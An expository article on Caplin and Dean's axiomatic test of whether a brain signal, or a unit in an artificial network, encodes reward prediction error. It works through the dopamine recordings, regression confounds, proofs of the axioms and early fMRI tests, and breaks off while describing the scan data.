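# Axiomatic tests of whether a brain or an artificial network encodes reward prediction error, value or belief

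## What is claimed when a signal is said to encode a quantity?

An axiomatic test of a signal is a list of conditions that measurements of the signal must meet if it encodes a particular quantity, regardless of the quantity's units of measurement or how the brain computes it. A signal here is any single number measured from a brain or a network, such as the firing rate of a cell or the activity of one artificial neuron. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean published such a list for dopamine in 2007 and 2008. Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain that many neuroscientists think carries a reward prediction error, which is the gap between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Researchers now make similar claims about artificial neural networks, reporting internal units that represent reward, value or belief.

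Saying that a signal encodes a quantity is a stronger claim than saying that the two are correlated. If the height of the column in a thermometer encodes temperature, it depends only on temperature, so it is the same in two equally warm rooms and always greater in a warmer one. A column that responded to sunlight instead would also tend to be high on warm days. Its height would correlate with temperature without encoding it, and a year of daily readings might not reveal the difference.

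### Reward prediction error and the dopamine recordings

In its simplest form, reward prediction error (RPE) is a subtraction:

RPE = reward received − reward expected

Someone with an even chance of winning $10 or nothing expects $5 on average. A win gives an error of +5 and a loss an error of −5, while a $10 payment that was certain all along gives an error of zero.

Most rewards come at the end of a sequence of events, and for these the usual formula is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s:

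δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

In this formula, r(t) is the reward at time t. V(t) is the value of the current state, meaning the total reward the animal can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. So the TD error is the reward now, plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. The animal learns by moving its estimate of the old state's value a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way toward the reward plus the discounted value of the new state. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a drop of juice worth 1, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.2 to 0.36 over the first two drops, and the error shrinks from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64 over the first three.

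Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, matched this formula to recordings from single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired the burst in response to the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell well below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. That moment came more than a second after the light, with no cue in between to mark the time.

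This follows the formula closely. For example, suppose the juice is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. The light comes without warning, so the state before it has a value of about 0. After training, the light has a value of 1.

| Event | TD error | What the neurons did |
|---|---|---|
| Juice with no warning | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = +1 | Burst |
| Light comes on, after training | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = +0.9 | Burst |
| Juice follows the light | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
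| Juice fails to follow the light | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | Pause |

The row showing the pause is the most informative, because we would not expect a cell that responded only to pleasant events to fall silent at that moment.

Some results fitted the theory less well. Each type of response appeared in only 55 to 80% of the neurons. As the theory would suggest, puffs of air to the hand and drops of saline in the mouth did not set off the bursts. But new objects that made the monkey turn and look did, usually for only a few presentations. Novelty is not obviously a reward, and the recordings alone do not show whether the monkeys found new things rewarding or the neurons were responding to something besides reward.

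### The usual test

The 1997 argument rested on the shape of the response in a few clear cases. Researchers needed a method for noisier data to go further, especially to study people. They assign a number to each reward, assume a learning rule and a learning rate, and calculate the prediction error the subject should have had on each trial. They then use regression to measure how closely the brain signal follows the calculated series (the "regressor").

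O'Doherty and colleagues did this in 2003 with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. According to Dean's *Neuroeconomics Lecture 1*, thirsty volunteers saw unfamiliar symbols that signalled either a neutral or a tasty juice. The experimenters measured reward by each volunteer's rating of how much they liked the juice, and assumed that expectations followed the TD rule. The calculated error correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dense input from dopamine neurons. A commentary in the same issue of *Neuron*, *Principles of pleasure prediction* (2003), counted this study and a companion by McClure and colleagues among the strongest evidence to date that the theory held for humans.

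The correlation supports four claims together: that the signal is an RPE, that liking ratings measure reward, that people learn by the TD rule, and that they learn at roughly the assumed rate. The last three are auxiliary assumptions, which the test needs but the theory does not. If the correlation had not appeared, a defender of the theory could have blamed any of them.

The monkey recordings had already given an example. Schultz and colleagues noted that the neurons paused at the usual time when juice came half a second late, but not when it came half a second early. Their model gives the light a separate weight for every moment that follows it, so after early juice it still predicts juice at the usual time and should produce a pause then. Later modellers changed the model's timekeeping and kept the prediction error. They may well have been right, since Schultz and colleagues had conceded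 in 1997 that almost nothing was known about how a brain represents a stimulus over time. But a theory is hard to test if its defenders can always blame a failed prediction on another assumption.

### Rival quantities

When a correlation does appear, several other quantities would have produced it too. The obvious ones are the reward received, with no expectation subtracted; value, which is how good an option or state is for the agent; surprise, which is how improbable an outcome was, whether good or bad; and salience, which is how strongly the outcome commands attention. When a reward is large and unexpected, prediction error and nearly all of these quantities are high. Only particular cases distinguish them. Juice that the monkey fully expected is still a reward, but its prediction error is zero. If expected juice fails to arrive, the outcome is surprising and the prediction error is negative.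 An experiment with few such cases cannot tell these quantities apart, however many trials it includes.

Dopamine researchers have defended several of these alternatives. Dean lists the salience hypothesis, the "incentive salience" hypothesis (roughly, that dopamine marks things as wanted) and an "agency" hypothesis (that dopamine helps an animal work out which events it caused). He objects that these and the RPE hypothesis are all theories about hidden variables, and that each side has been free to define its own.

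Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, compared a subject's prediction errors with those a researcher would calculate by assuming the wrong learning rate. They found that in any experiment where the probabilities and sizes of the rewards stay fixed, the two series correlate at about 0.71 or more, however wrong the assumed rate is.

The figure is easy to check at the extremes. With a learning rate near zero, the expectation barely moves, so the prediction error is essentially the reward minus a constant. With a learning rate of 1, the expectation equals the previous reward, so the prediction error is the current reward minus the previous one. If successive rewards are independent, these two series have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The correlation is higher when the two learning rates are closer together. For rates of 0.2 and 0.7, Wilson and Niv's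 formula gives 0.91.

At the first of those extremes, a learning rate of zero, the series of prediction errors is the same as the series of rewards, so in these experiments any calculated prediction error will correlate strongly with reward. Wilson and Niv calculated that with 50 trials and a typical level of scanner noise, every pairing of true and assumed learning rates gives a result that is significant at p < 0.001. A region that responded to reward regardless of expectation would therefore pass as an RPE region.

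Wilson and Niv then reanalysed two real experiments. In one, 16 people chose among stimuli with fixed payoffs, including a risky one that paid 0 or 40 cents with equal chance. They tried every learning rate from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and for most subjects the best and worst rates fitted activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, almost equally well. In the other experiment, the payoffs of four options drifted over time, which makes the prediction-error series more sensitive to the assumed rate. The signal in the region they examined, at the front of the brain, correlated significantly with prediction error when they assumed a low learning rate and with value when they assumed a high one, so which quantity the region appeared to encode depended on the rate they chose.

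Wilson and Niv rightly do not dismiss such studies. The fact that a poor guess at the learning rate does little harm is useful for finding *where* in the brain signals related to learning occur, but it is a problem for determining *what* a region encodes. For the latter, they recommend better-designed tasks and a stricter analysis that tests each component of the error separately: the signal must rise with the reward received and fall with the reward expected.

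This worry has practical consequences for research on the ventral striatum. Klein-Flügge, Hunt and colleagues (2011), in *Dissociable Reward and Timing Signals in Human Midbrain and Ventral Striatum*, varied both the size and the timing of rewards. Activity in the midbrain, where the dopamine neurons are, behaved like a TD error. Activity in the ventral striatum instead followed the timing of the reward, which mattered for the subjects' behaviour in that task, and not its size. Other work still builds on the 2003 reading. *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, by Bucher, Yan and colleagues, describes a project that treats it as established that the ventral striatum encodes RPE, and uses the region's activity to infer what people expect.

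### Asking whether any version of the theory could fit

Economists faced the same difficulty with utility, a number for how much a person wants each option. They use it to explain choices, but nobody can observe it. In *Axiomatic Models in Economics and Neuroscience*, Dean (2010) describes two ways to proceed. A researcher can test a particular utility function, such as one based on calories or price, but a failure rules out only that function. Or the researcher can work out which patterns of choice no utility function could produce, and look for those. Paul Samuelson took the second approach in the 1930s, and economists call the result revealed preference.

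In Dean's example, someone picks Jaffa cakes over a Kit Kat, a Kit Kat over crisps, and crisps over Jaffa cakes. If utilities explained these choices, Jaffa cakes would need a higher utility than themselves, which is impossible. The whole theory therefore fails for this person, and showing this requires no assumptions about what makes a snack attractive.

A regression does not show whether a person's choices maximize utility, because significant coefficients are, in Dean's words, "neither necessary nor sufficient" for utility maximization. Suppose a person prefers lighter snacks on weekdays and heavier ones at weekends. Because there are more weekdays, a regression of choice on calories may well give a significant result, although no single ranking of the snacks fits the person's choices. Another person may follow a stable ranking that has nothing to do with calories, and the regression will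 find no effect.

A drawback of exact conditions is that one careless choice in a year of consistent ones is enough to violate them. Dean proposes measuring how far the data are from passing and comparing that with the distance for random choices. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, 93 people each made 50 choices. Only 22 of the people were perfectly consistent, but 91 came closer to consistency than 95% of simulated random choosers. Measuring distance seems a reasonable solution, though it turns a yes-or-no test into a matter of degree and requires someone to choose a threshold for passing.

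RPE has at least as many unobserved parts as utility. The reward might be the amount of money or juice, or some curved function of it. The expectation might come from TD learning or from Bayesian updating (revising probabilities by the rules of probability theory), with any starting beliefs. The difference between reward and expectation need not be a plain subtraction. *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning* (Caplin and Dean, 2007) treats all of these versions as one class and identifies three conditions they share: one on how the signal ranks prizes, one on how it ranks gambles, and one on prizes that were certain in advance. Caplin and Dean wrote that if a signal violates these conditions, the RPE model is "fundamentally wrong, not merely misspecified." *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics* (Caplin and Dean, 2008) gives the full treatment.

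Their method uses lotteries, which are sets of prizes with known probabilities, so it needs no theory of how subjects learn the odds. This is an advantage, but it limits what the test covers, because animals outside the laboratory mostly have to work the odds out. In 2025 *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* examined that harder case, with mice choosing between two options while the hidden state of the task switched at random. The study states that rigorous tests of the RPE hypothesis need assumptions about how the brain gets from what it senses to what it predicts. It compared a wide set of models, and those with Bayesian updating best matched both the choices and the dopamine. This is a careful version of the older approach, and its conclusion covers only the models in the set.

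### The objection from economics

Some economists thought the whole enterprise was misconceived. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argued that brain data can neither confirm nor refute economic theories, because those theories are about choices and make no predictions about brains. They called it "an unreasonable burden" to demand that a theory account for both choices and brain data. They also argued that if two theories of what goes on in the head predict different choices, ordinary choice data can separate them, and if they predict the same choices, an economist has no reason to care which is true.

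Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data*, accept much of this. They agree that it is no use commenting on an existing theory of choice with brain scans, and conclude that researchers must write new theories that include the brain measurement itself. Their RPE model does this by taking dopamine responses to lottery prizes as its basic data and defining "reward" as whatever those responses reveal it to be. They reply to the dilemma that economists have a bewildering number of possible models to choose from, and that observing the steps between situation and choice is an efficient way to narrow the search.

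I think the first reply is complete, but the second depends on results that have yet to appear. Dean himself says in his lecture that neuroscience has so far inspired "surprisingly little" new economic theory. But the dilemma is about what economists should spend their time on, and it doesn't bear on whether dopamine encodes RPE.

### The same question in artificial networks

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. The number a neuron produces for a given input is its activation. A direction is a fixed set of weights used to add many activations into a single number. A feature is a neuron, a direction or a learned unit that researchers take to stand for something.

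Researchers look for features in two main ways. They train a probe, a small model that reads a chosen quantity from the activations, or they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the first network's activations from many learned units, only a few of which are active at a time. With a sparse autoencoder, they then name each unit according to the inputs that activate it.

A probe is similar to the brain-scan regression run in the opposite direction, and it has the same weaknesses. Someone must decide what the reward or value is on each training example, which is an auxiliary assumption, and a probe trained to find value may instead find something correlated with it. Naming a unit after the inputs that activate it is no safer, because the same inputs may be both surprising and rewarding. In a network, unlike a brain, an experimenter can read every activation exactly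 and run the same input as often as necessary. The experimenter can also make an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation, and see how the output changes. This matters because a probe can read a quantity that the rest of the network does not use.

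## What three conditions define a reward prediction error, and what do they prove?

To run Caplin and Dean's test, an experimenter tells a subject the odds of a lottery, reveals which prize came up, and records the signal at that moment. A prize is any outcome, such as winning $5, and e(z) is the lottery that always gives prize z. The response function δ(z, p) is the size of the signal when prize z comes from lottery p. It is defined only if z has some chance of coming up in p, since an experimenter can't record the response to a prize that never comes up. This restriction causes most of the difficulty in the theorem.

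### The claim as two functions

In this setting, a signal encodes RPE if two functions exist. The reward function r gives a number to every lottery, and r(z), short for r(e(z)), is the reward of a prize. The combining function E takes the reward received and the reward predicted, in that order, and gives the signal. They must meet these requirements:

1. δ(z, p) = E(r(z), r(p)) for every prize and lottery in the data.
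2. E rises strictly with the reward received and falls strictly with the reward predicted.
3. E(a, a) is the same number whichever prize has the reward a.

Requirement 1 means that the prize and the lottery affect the signal only through their rewards. If two lotteries predict the same reward, a prize that both contain must give the same signal from each, even if one lottery is riskier. Requirement 3 concerns prizes that the subject fully expected. Subtraction, E(a, b) = a − b, meets requirements 2 and 3. So do the cube of the difference and, if all rewards are positive, the difference of the logarithms. The signal qualifies if at least one pair of functions meets all three requirements.

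In his lecture, Dean starts with separate functions for the reward a subject experiences from a prize and the reward the subject predicts from a lottery. He then requires the two to agree when the prize is certain, which is equivalent to using a single r. Without that link, the two scales would be unrelated, and a prize could not be compared with its lottery.

### The conditions, and why every prediction error meets them

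The functions r and E cannot be observed, but if they exist, the observable signal δ must satisfy certain conditions. Caplin and Dean list three. Each condition applies to all prizes z and w, and all lotteries p and q, for which the signals involved exist.

- Consistent prize ordering (A1): if δ(z, p) > δ(w, p), then δ(z, q) > δ(w, q).
- Consistent lottery ordering (A2): if δ(z, p) > δ(z, q), then δ(w, p) > δ(w, q).
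- No-surprise equivalence (A3): δ(z, e(z)) = δ(w, e(w)).

For example, suppose that winning $5 gives a larger signal than losing $5 when the odds are even. A1 then requires the same when the odds are long. Suppose also that a win gives a larger signal at long odds than at even odds. A2 then requires a loss to give a larger signal at long odds too, though "larger" may mean "less negative" for a loss. A3 requires a certain win and a certain loss to give the same signal.

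To prove A1, assume that r and E exist and that δ(z, p) > δ(w, p). By Requirement 1, E(r(z), r(p)) > E(r(w), r(p)). The predicted reward is the same on both sides, and E rises with the reward received, so r(z) must be greater than r(w). Since z has the greater reward, the inequality also holds when q replaces p, so E(r(z), r(q)) > E(r(w), r(q)) and therefore δ(z, q) > δ(w, q).

The proof of A2 holds the prize fixed instead. If δ(z, p) > δ(z, q), then r(p) < r(q), because E falls as the predicted reward rises. Any other prize that both lotteries contain therefore also gives a larger signal from p than from q. For A3, δ(z, e(z)) is E(r(z), r(z)) and δ(w, e(w)) is E(r(w), r(w)), and requirement 3 makes these equal.

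A1 and A2 also preserve ties. If two prizes gave equal signals from p but unequal signals from q, A1 applied to q would imply that their signals from p were unequal too, which contradicts the assumption.

### A worked example, and how the rivals fail

In this example, the two prizes are a win of 5 and a loss of 5, and the signal is the reward received minus the average reward. At a 0.25 chance of winning, the average reward is 0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 5 = −2.5, so the signal is 7.5 after a win and −2.5 after a loss.

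| Chance of winning | Expected reward | Signal for a win | Signal for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | cannot occur | 0 |
| 0.25 | −2.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −7.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | cannot occur |

A1 holds because the signal for a win is larger than the signal for a loss in each row. A2 holds because the signals for wins and losses both fall from one row to the next between 0.25 and 0.75, where both prizes can occur. The two certain outcomes both give 0, which satisfies A3. Dean draws the same test as a graph, with the chance of winning on the horizontal axis and a line for each prize. The lines must not cross, they must slope in the same direction, and their endpoints must be level.

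We can apply the same check to the rival quantities from the previous section. Here surprise is 1 minus the probability of the outcome. Salience has no agreed formula, so the table uses a common stand-in, the absolute value of the prediction error.

| Signal | Wins, at chances of winning of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | Losses, at chances of winning of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Conditions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
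| Reward received | 5, 5, 5, 5 | −5, −5, −5, −5 | A3 |
| Reward predicted | −2.5, 0, 2.5, 5 | −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 | A3 |
| Surprise | 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | A1 and A2 |
| Unsigned error | 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0 | 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 | A1 and A2 |

A signal that responds only to the reward received always ranks a win above a loss, so it passes A1. It passes A2 because the odds don't affect it. It fails only on the certain prizes, where a win gives 5 and a loss gives −5. A signal that follows only the prediction, here the value of the lottery, also fails only on the certain prizes. An experimenter who left them out could not reject either signal. Including them lets the test reject the reward-only signal, which, by Wilson and Niv's calculation, would pass a regression.

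Surprise passes A3, because a certain outcome is never surprising, but fails A1 and A2. A win is more surprising than a loss when the chance of winning is 0.25, but less surprising when it is 0.75, which breaks A1. Raising the chance of winning from 0.25 to 0.75 also makes a win less surprising and a loss more surprising, which breaks A2. On Dean's graph, the lines for wins and losses slope in opposite directions and cross in the middle.

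A signal can also break A2 alone. Suppose it gives 7.5, 5 and 2.5 for wins as the odds improve, −5 for every uncertain loss, and 0 for both certain outcomes. Wins give a higher signal than losses whenever the outcome is uncertain, and the two certain outcomes give the same signal, but the odds change only the response to wins. Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues (2012), in *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error*, describe an earlier study of electrical activity at the scalp that found roughly this pattern. They suspected that the study may have been too weak to detect an effect of probability on the response to losses. The same concern applies whenever an axiom appears to fail because no effect was found.

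### With two prizes, the conditions are enough

Every RPE signal meets the conditions. With two prizes, the converse also holds, so any signal that meets them has an RPE representation. Caplin and Dean state this for finite data in their second 2008 paper. The proof constructs r and E from the recorded signals.

Call the prizes x and y, and suppose the experimenter has recorded both prizes from each of several uncertain lotteries, and each prize when it was certain. By A3, the certain prizes share one signal, c. By A1, there are three possibilities: x gives the larger signal from every uncertain lottery, y does, or they always tie. Take the case where x does. (If y does, swap the names.)

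We first define r(p) = −δ(x, p) for the uncertain lotteries. The idea is that if getting x from a lottery produces a large signal, the subject did not expect much from that lottery. By A2, ranking the lotteries by the signals for y gives the same order.

The same rule gives the reward of x, which is r(x) = −c. It cannot give the reward of y, because x never comes from the lottery that always pays y, so we have to use the signals for y. If y gives exactly c from some uncertain lottery, set r(y) equal to that lottery's reward. Otherwise, choose a number for r(y) that is

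- above the reward of every lottery from which y gives more than c,
- below the reward of every lottery from which y gives less than c, and
- below r(x).

A2 ensures that the first two instructions do not conflict. The third does not conflict with them either, because if y gives c or more from a lottery, x gives more than c from it, so the lottery's reward is already below r(x) = −c.

We still need to define E. When the prize received is x, let E(r(x), b) = −b for every predicted reward b. When it is y, let E(r(y), r(p)) = δ(y, p) for the uncertain lotteries and E(r(y), r(y)) = c. This may leave E undefined for getting y when x was certain. No experiment can record that signal, so we can give E any value there that keeps it falling as the predicted reward rises.

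These functions reproduce every recorded signal because we copied them from the signals. E falls with the predicted reward, for x by definition and for y because of A2 and where we placed r(y). E rises with the reward received because x gives a larger signal than y from every uncertain lottery, and the values at the two certain lotteries follow the same order. Both prizes give the signal c when fully expected. If x and y always tie, we can use the simpler construction r(x) = r(y) = −c and E(a, b) = −b.

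In the worked example, the rule assigns rewards of −7.5, −5 and −2.5 to the lotteries with chances of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and a reward of 0 to a win. Every uncertain loss gives less than 0, so the reward of a loss can be any number below −7.5, such as −8, −10 or −1,000. If we choose −10, the five rewards are −10, −7.5, −5, −2.5 and 0, which are the expected rewards in the table, each lowered by 5.

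### With three prizes, they are not

With more prizes, a signal can meet all three conditions and still have no RPE representation. Suppose one lottery pays x or y, another pays y or z, and another pays x or z, and the experimenter records these signals:

| Lottery | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | 1 | −1 | |
| y or z | | 1 | −1 |
| x or z | −1 | | 1 |

If every certain prize gives 0, A3 holds. A1 and A2 cannot be violated here, because each compares two prizes across two lotteries that both contain them, and any two of these lotteries have only one prize in common. But the top row implies that x has a higher reward than y, the middle row that y has a higher reward than z, and the bottom row that z has a higher reward than x. No set of numbers can satisfy all three, which is the same contradiction as in the circle of Jaffa cakes, Kit Kat and crisps.

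An obvious remedy is to add a lottery that can pay any of the three prizes. By A1, it would have to rank each pair in the same way as the lottery that contains only that pair, and since three signals from one lottery cannot form a circle, the signal would fail. That deals with this example, but lotteries can form a circle too:

| Lottery | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | 4 | 3 | |
| y or z | | 2 | 1 |
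| x or z | 5 | | 0 |
| x, y or z | 10 | 9 | 8 |

In every row, x now gives a larger signal than y, and y a larger signal than z, and every prize gives its largest signal from the lottery with all three, so A1 and A2 hold. But the columns imply contradictory predictions. Since y gives a larger signal from "x or y" than from "y or z", the predicted reward must be lower for "x or y" than for "y or z". By the same reasoning, the signals for z imply that it is lower for "y or z" than for "x or z", and the signals for x imply that it is lower for "x or z" than for "x or y".

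A1 and A2 can also miss violations that don't involve circles. Suppose prize x gives a larger signal than prize y from some lottery, and prize z gives a larger signal from lottery p than from lottery q. Then x is the better prize and p predicts less reward, so x from p must give a larger signal than y from q. If the experimenter sees neither x from q nor y from p, neither A1 nor A2 covers this comparison.

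Caplin and Dean repair the theorem by adding two conditions and assuming data on every possible lottery. Uniform continuity (A4) means that a small enough change in a lottery causes only a small change in the signal, and that the same threshold for "small enough" applies to every lottery. Separation (A5) means that if two prizes give different signals from one lottery, their signals differ by at least some fixed positive amount in every lottery that contains both. In symbols, if δ(z, p) ≠ δ(w, p), then |δ(z, q) − δ(w, q)| has a greatest lower bound above zero over all lotteries q that contain z and w. For any number of prizes, a signal that meets A4 and A5 has an RPE representation if and only if it also meets A1 to A3.

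Continuity (A4) rules out the circle of lotteries. If we give the missing prize in each of the three two-prize lotteries a small enough chance, A4 ensures that the signals for the other two prizes barely change, so every strict comparison still holds. All three lotteries now contain all three prizes, so A2 applies to each pair. Each comparison that involved y or z must therefore hold for x as well. The signals for x alone would then have to form a circle, which is impossible for numbers.

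Separation (A5) deals with prize-lottery pairs that cannot occur, such as a win from a lottery with no wins. E must be defined for these pairs too, and the natural choice is the limit of the signals as the chance of a win shrinks toward zero. Without A5, the signals for two prizes could differ at every step but have the same limit, and E would then not rise strictly.

The general theorem is of limited practical help because no experimenter can record signals from infinitely many lotteries, and a finite set of measurements can neither confirm nor refute continuity. With three or more prizes, an experimenter would have to look for circles and missing comparisons directly. Caplin, Dean and their collaborators avoided this problem in their brain-scan experiment by using only two prizes, winning $5 and losing $5.

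### What can pass

A signal that never changes, such as the reading from an unplugged electrode, satisfies all three axioms. A1 and A2 only require differences in the signal to be consistent with one another, so a signal with no differences cannot violate them, and A3 holds trivially. The matching representation gives every prize and lottery the same reward. An experimenter therefore has to show separately that the signal responds to both the prizes and the odds. Talmi and colleagues did this by requiring the odds to have a significant effect on the signal for wins and for losses separately.

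All three conditions still hold if the signal's sign is reversed. Multiplying the worked example by −1 gives −7.5, −5 and −2.5 for wins as the odds of winning improve, and 2.5, 5 and 7.5 for losses. The representation then assigns a higher reward to losing. The subject might prefer to lose, but more likely the signal measures how much worse the outcome was than expected. The conditions alone can't be used to tell which is true, because they define reward by the signal itself. Talmi and colleagues therefore allowed the signal to be either stronger or weaker for better outcomes, and added the assumption that people prefer winning.

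A stranger case is a signal with the following values:

| Chance of winning | Signal for a win | Signal for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cannot occur | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | cannot occur |

The signal is always higher for wins than for losses, it rises for both as the odds of winning improve, and it is the same for all certain outcomes, so it meets all three conditions. It also equals reward minus predicted reward if a win has a reward of 0, a loss has a reward of −4, and the lotteries with win chances of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 predict −1, −2 and −3. For example, a loss at even odds gives −4 − (−2) = −2, as in the table, and the other entries also match. But in this representation a 75% chance of winning predicts *less* reward than a 25% chance, although winning is better than losing.

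This can happen because A2 requires the signal to rank lotteries the same way after a win as after a loss, but that ranking may be wrong. The definition doesn't specify how r(p) relates to the probabilities in p. I doubt that many real signals behave like this, and an experimenter who looked at the recovered rewards would notice. Dean calls the rewards and predictions recovered in the brain-scan experiment "sensible", but he still considers it an open question how such numbers relate to rewards and beliefs in the ordinary sense.

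### Why a pass gives only a ranking

If r and E represent a signal, r can be replaced with any function that keeps the same order, as long as E is adjusted to undo the change before combining the two rewards. The new pair gives exactly the same signals. In the worked example, the rewards −10, −7.5, −5, −2.5 and 0 could become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100. So the signal cannot show that winning is twice as good as something else, or that one improvement in the odds is worth more than another.

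Economists know this about utility. Dean assigns Jaffa cakes, a Kit Kat and crisps utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and then of 354, 0 and −110,020. Both sets predict the same choices, so there is no point in arguing about which is right.

Many brain studies assume more than a ranking. Caplin and Dean object that quantitative tests usually treat a larger dopamine response as evidence of a larger difference in reward, which requires "somewhat harsh assumptions". The regressions described in the previous section go further and assume that the signal is proportional to the difference, apart from a constant and noise. Caplin and Dean do not rule out such assumptions, but define stronger representations that each make an extra assumption explicit. In *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error*, Caplin (2010) describes the intended next step, which is to amend the theory if the data fail the conditions and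 refine it if they pass.

The additive representation requires that δ(z, p) = G(r(z) − r(p)), where G is some strictly increasing function. Only the gap between the reward received and the reward predicted now matters, so equal signals mean equal gaps. This has consequences that the basic version lacks. Suppose that x from p gives the same signal as y from q, and that y from s gives the same signal as z from p. Then

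r(x) − r(p) = r(y) − r(q)

r(y) − r(s) = r(z) − r(p)

Adding the equations and cancelling r(y) and r(p) leaves r(x) − r(s) = r(z) − r(q). Receiving x from s must therefore give the same signal as receiving z from q, which an experimenter can check. Even here, a signal of 4 indicates a larger gap than a signal of 2, but not necessarily one twice as large, because G need not be a straight line.

The expected-reward representation instead requires r(p), the reward of a lottery, to be the average of the rewards of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, as in the standard economic theory of choice under risk. If a win is better than a loss, a better chance of winning must then predict more reward, so the strange signal above does not fit this representation.

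With three or more prizes, this version can also measure how far apart the rewards are. Suppose a lottery pays $10 with probability 0.1, $50 with probability 0.27 and nothing otherwise, and suppose that getting the $10 gives exactly the signal of a certain prize. E falls strictly with the predicted reward, so the lottery must predict exactly the reward of $10. If we set the reward of nothing to 0 and that of $50 to 100, then

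r($10) = 0.1 × r($10) + 0.27 × 100 + 0.63 × 0

which gives r($10) = 30. The choice of 0 and 100 was arbitrary, as with the zero and the degree on a thermometer, but once we have made it the position of $10 is fixed.

The choice-consistent representation links the signal to behaviour by requiring that the subject choose the lottery with the highest r from any set. If the subject picks a win over a loss, the win must have the higher reward, so a reversed signal fails. The table shows how each version handles the three awkward signals for a subject who prefers winning and better odds.

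| Signal that passes A1 to A3 | Additive | Expected-reward | Choice-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Fits | Fits | Fails |
| Reversed | Fits | Fits | Fails |
| Better odds predict less reward | Fits | Fails | Fails |

Caplin and Dean did not make choice-consistency part of the definition, although it would exclude all three, and I think they were right. They considered it more usual to see dopamine as one component of a larger process of learning and choice. On that view, a signal could be a true prediction error for one part of the brain even if other parts sometimes overrode it, and the subject's choices would then not follow r.

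### When the subject has to learn the odds

All these versions assume that the subject's expectations depend only on the lottery. But a subject who learns from experience can expect different rewards from the same lottery on different days. Dean considers a 2004 model by Redish, in which the signal is the reward of the prize minus a running estimate of the lottery's value. He notes that the model can explain any dopamine activity if the data include only prizes, lotteries and signals, because the estimate can change freely.

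Dean's remedy is to also record the history of earlier prizes from the lottery, so that the response function becomes δ(z, p, h). He then suggests three conditions. First, if one prize gives a larger signal than another after some history, it must do so after every history. Second, replacing a worse prize in the history with a better one must lower the current signal, because the subject now expects more. Third, the further back the replacement, the smaller its effect must be. With a learning rate of 0.2, for instance, the latest prize has a weight of 0.2 in the estimate, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.128. Dean calls these conditions "pseudo axioms" and offers no proof that a signal meeting them must be a prediction error.

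## What did the first tests on human brain scans find?

Caplin and Dean worked with two neuroscientists, Paul Glimcher and Robb Rutledge, to test their conditions on people for the first time. The four published two papers in 2010. In the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* paper, activity in the nucleus accumbens, in the ventral striatum, met all three conditions. The *Journal of Neuroscience* paper covers more of the brain and reports that activity in one region, the anterior insula, did not meet them all.

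Both papers almost certainly describe the same scans. In his lecture, Dean says that 14 subjects each did 256 trials in the scanner and that the team dropped two of them for moving too much. The remaining 12 would account for 3,072 trials. Dean's slides from October 2010, which show the accumbens and the insula one after the other, list 12 subjects and 2,975 trials, 97% of that total. The accumbens result therefore counts as one finding published in two journals, not as a finding and its replication.

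### The gambling task

The prizes were winning $5 and losing $5. The five lotteries of interest gave a win with probability 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With only two prizes, the team had to check only axioms A1 to A3.

On each trial, a subject saw one of these five lotteries and a decoy from a second set, and chose which to play. A sensible person would accept a certain loss of $5 only if the decoy was worse. Talmi and colleagues, who later used a similar design, gave every decoy a lower expected value than the lottery they wanted subjects to pick. Having to choose presumably also made subjects look at the odds, which matters because the test assumes that they know which lottery is being played.

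Subjects received $35 for turning up and $100 to gamble with. Every win or loss in the scanner changed the amount they took home, which ranged from $100 to $230. They practised for 64 trials outside the scanner, then each spent about three hours being scanned.

An experiment needs both long and short odds to distinguish prediction error from unsigned error, the stand-in for salience. If the experiment had used only the lottery with a 0.25 chance of winning, the prediction error would have been 7.5 after a win and −2.5 after a loss, and the unsigned error 7.5 and 2.5. Both signals are higher after a win, so they would have correlated perfectly. With only a 0.75 chance of winning, the prediction error would have been 2.5 after a win and −7.5 after a loss, and the unsigned error 2.5 and 7.5, so the correlation would have been perfectly negative.

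### From blood oxygen to eight numbers

An fMRI scanner measures blood oxygen, not dopamine, and takes a reading about every two seconds for each 3 mm cube of tissue. The conclusion therefore applies to blood oxygen in a region, and inputs to the nucleus accumbens other than dopamine can also change its blood oxygen. Testing whether dopamine itself meets the conditions required a separate experiment that measured dopamine directly.

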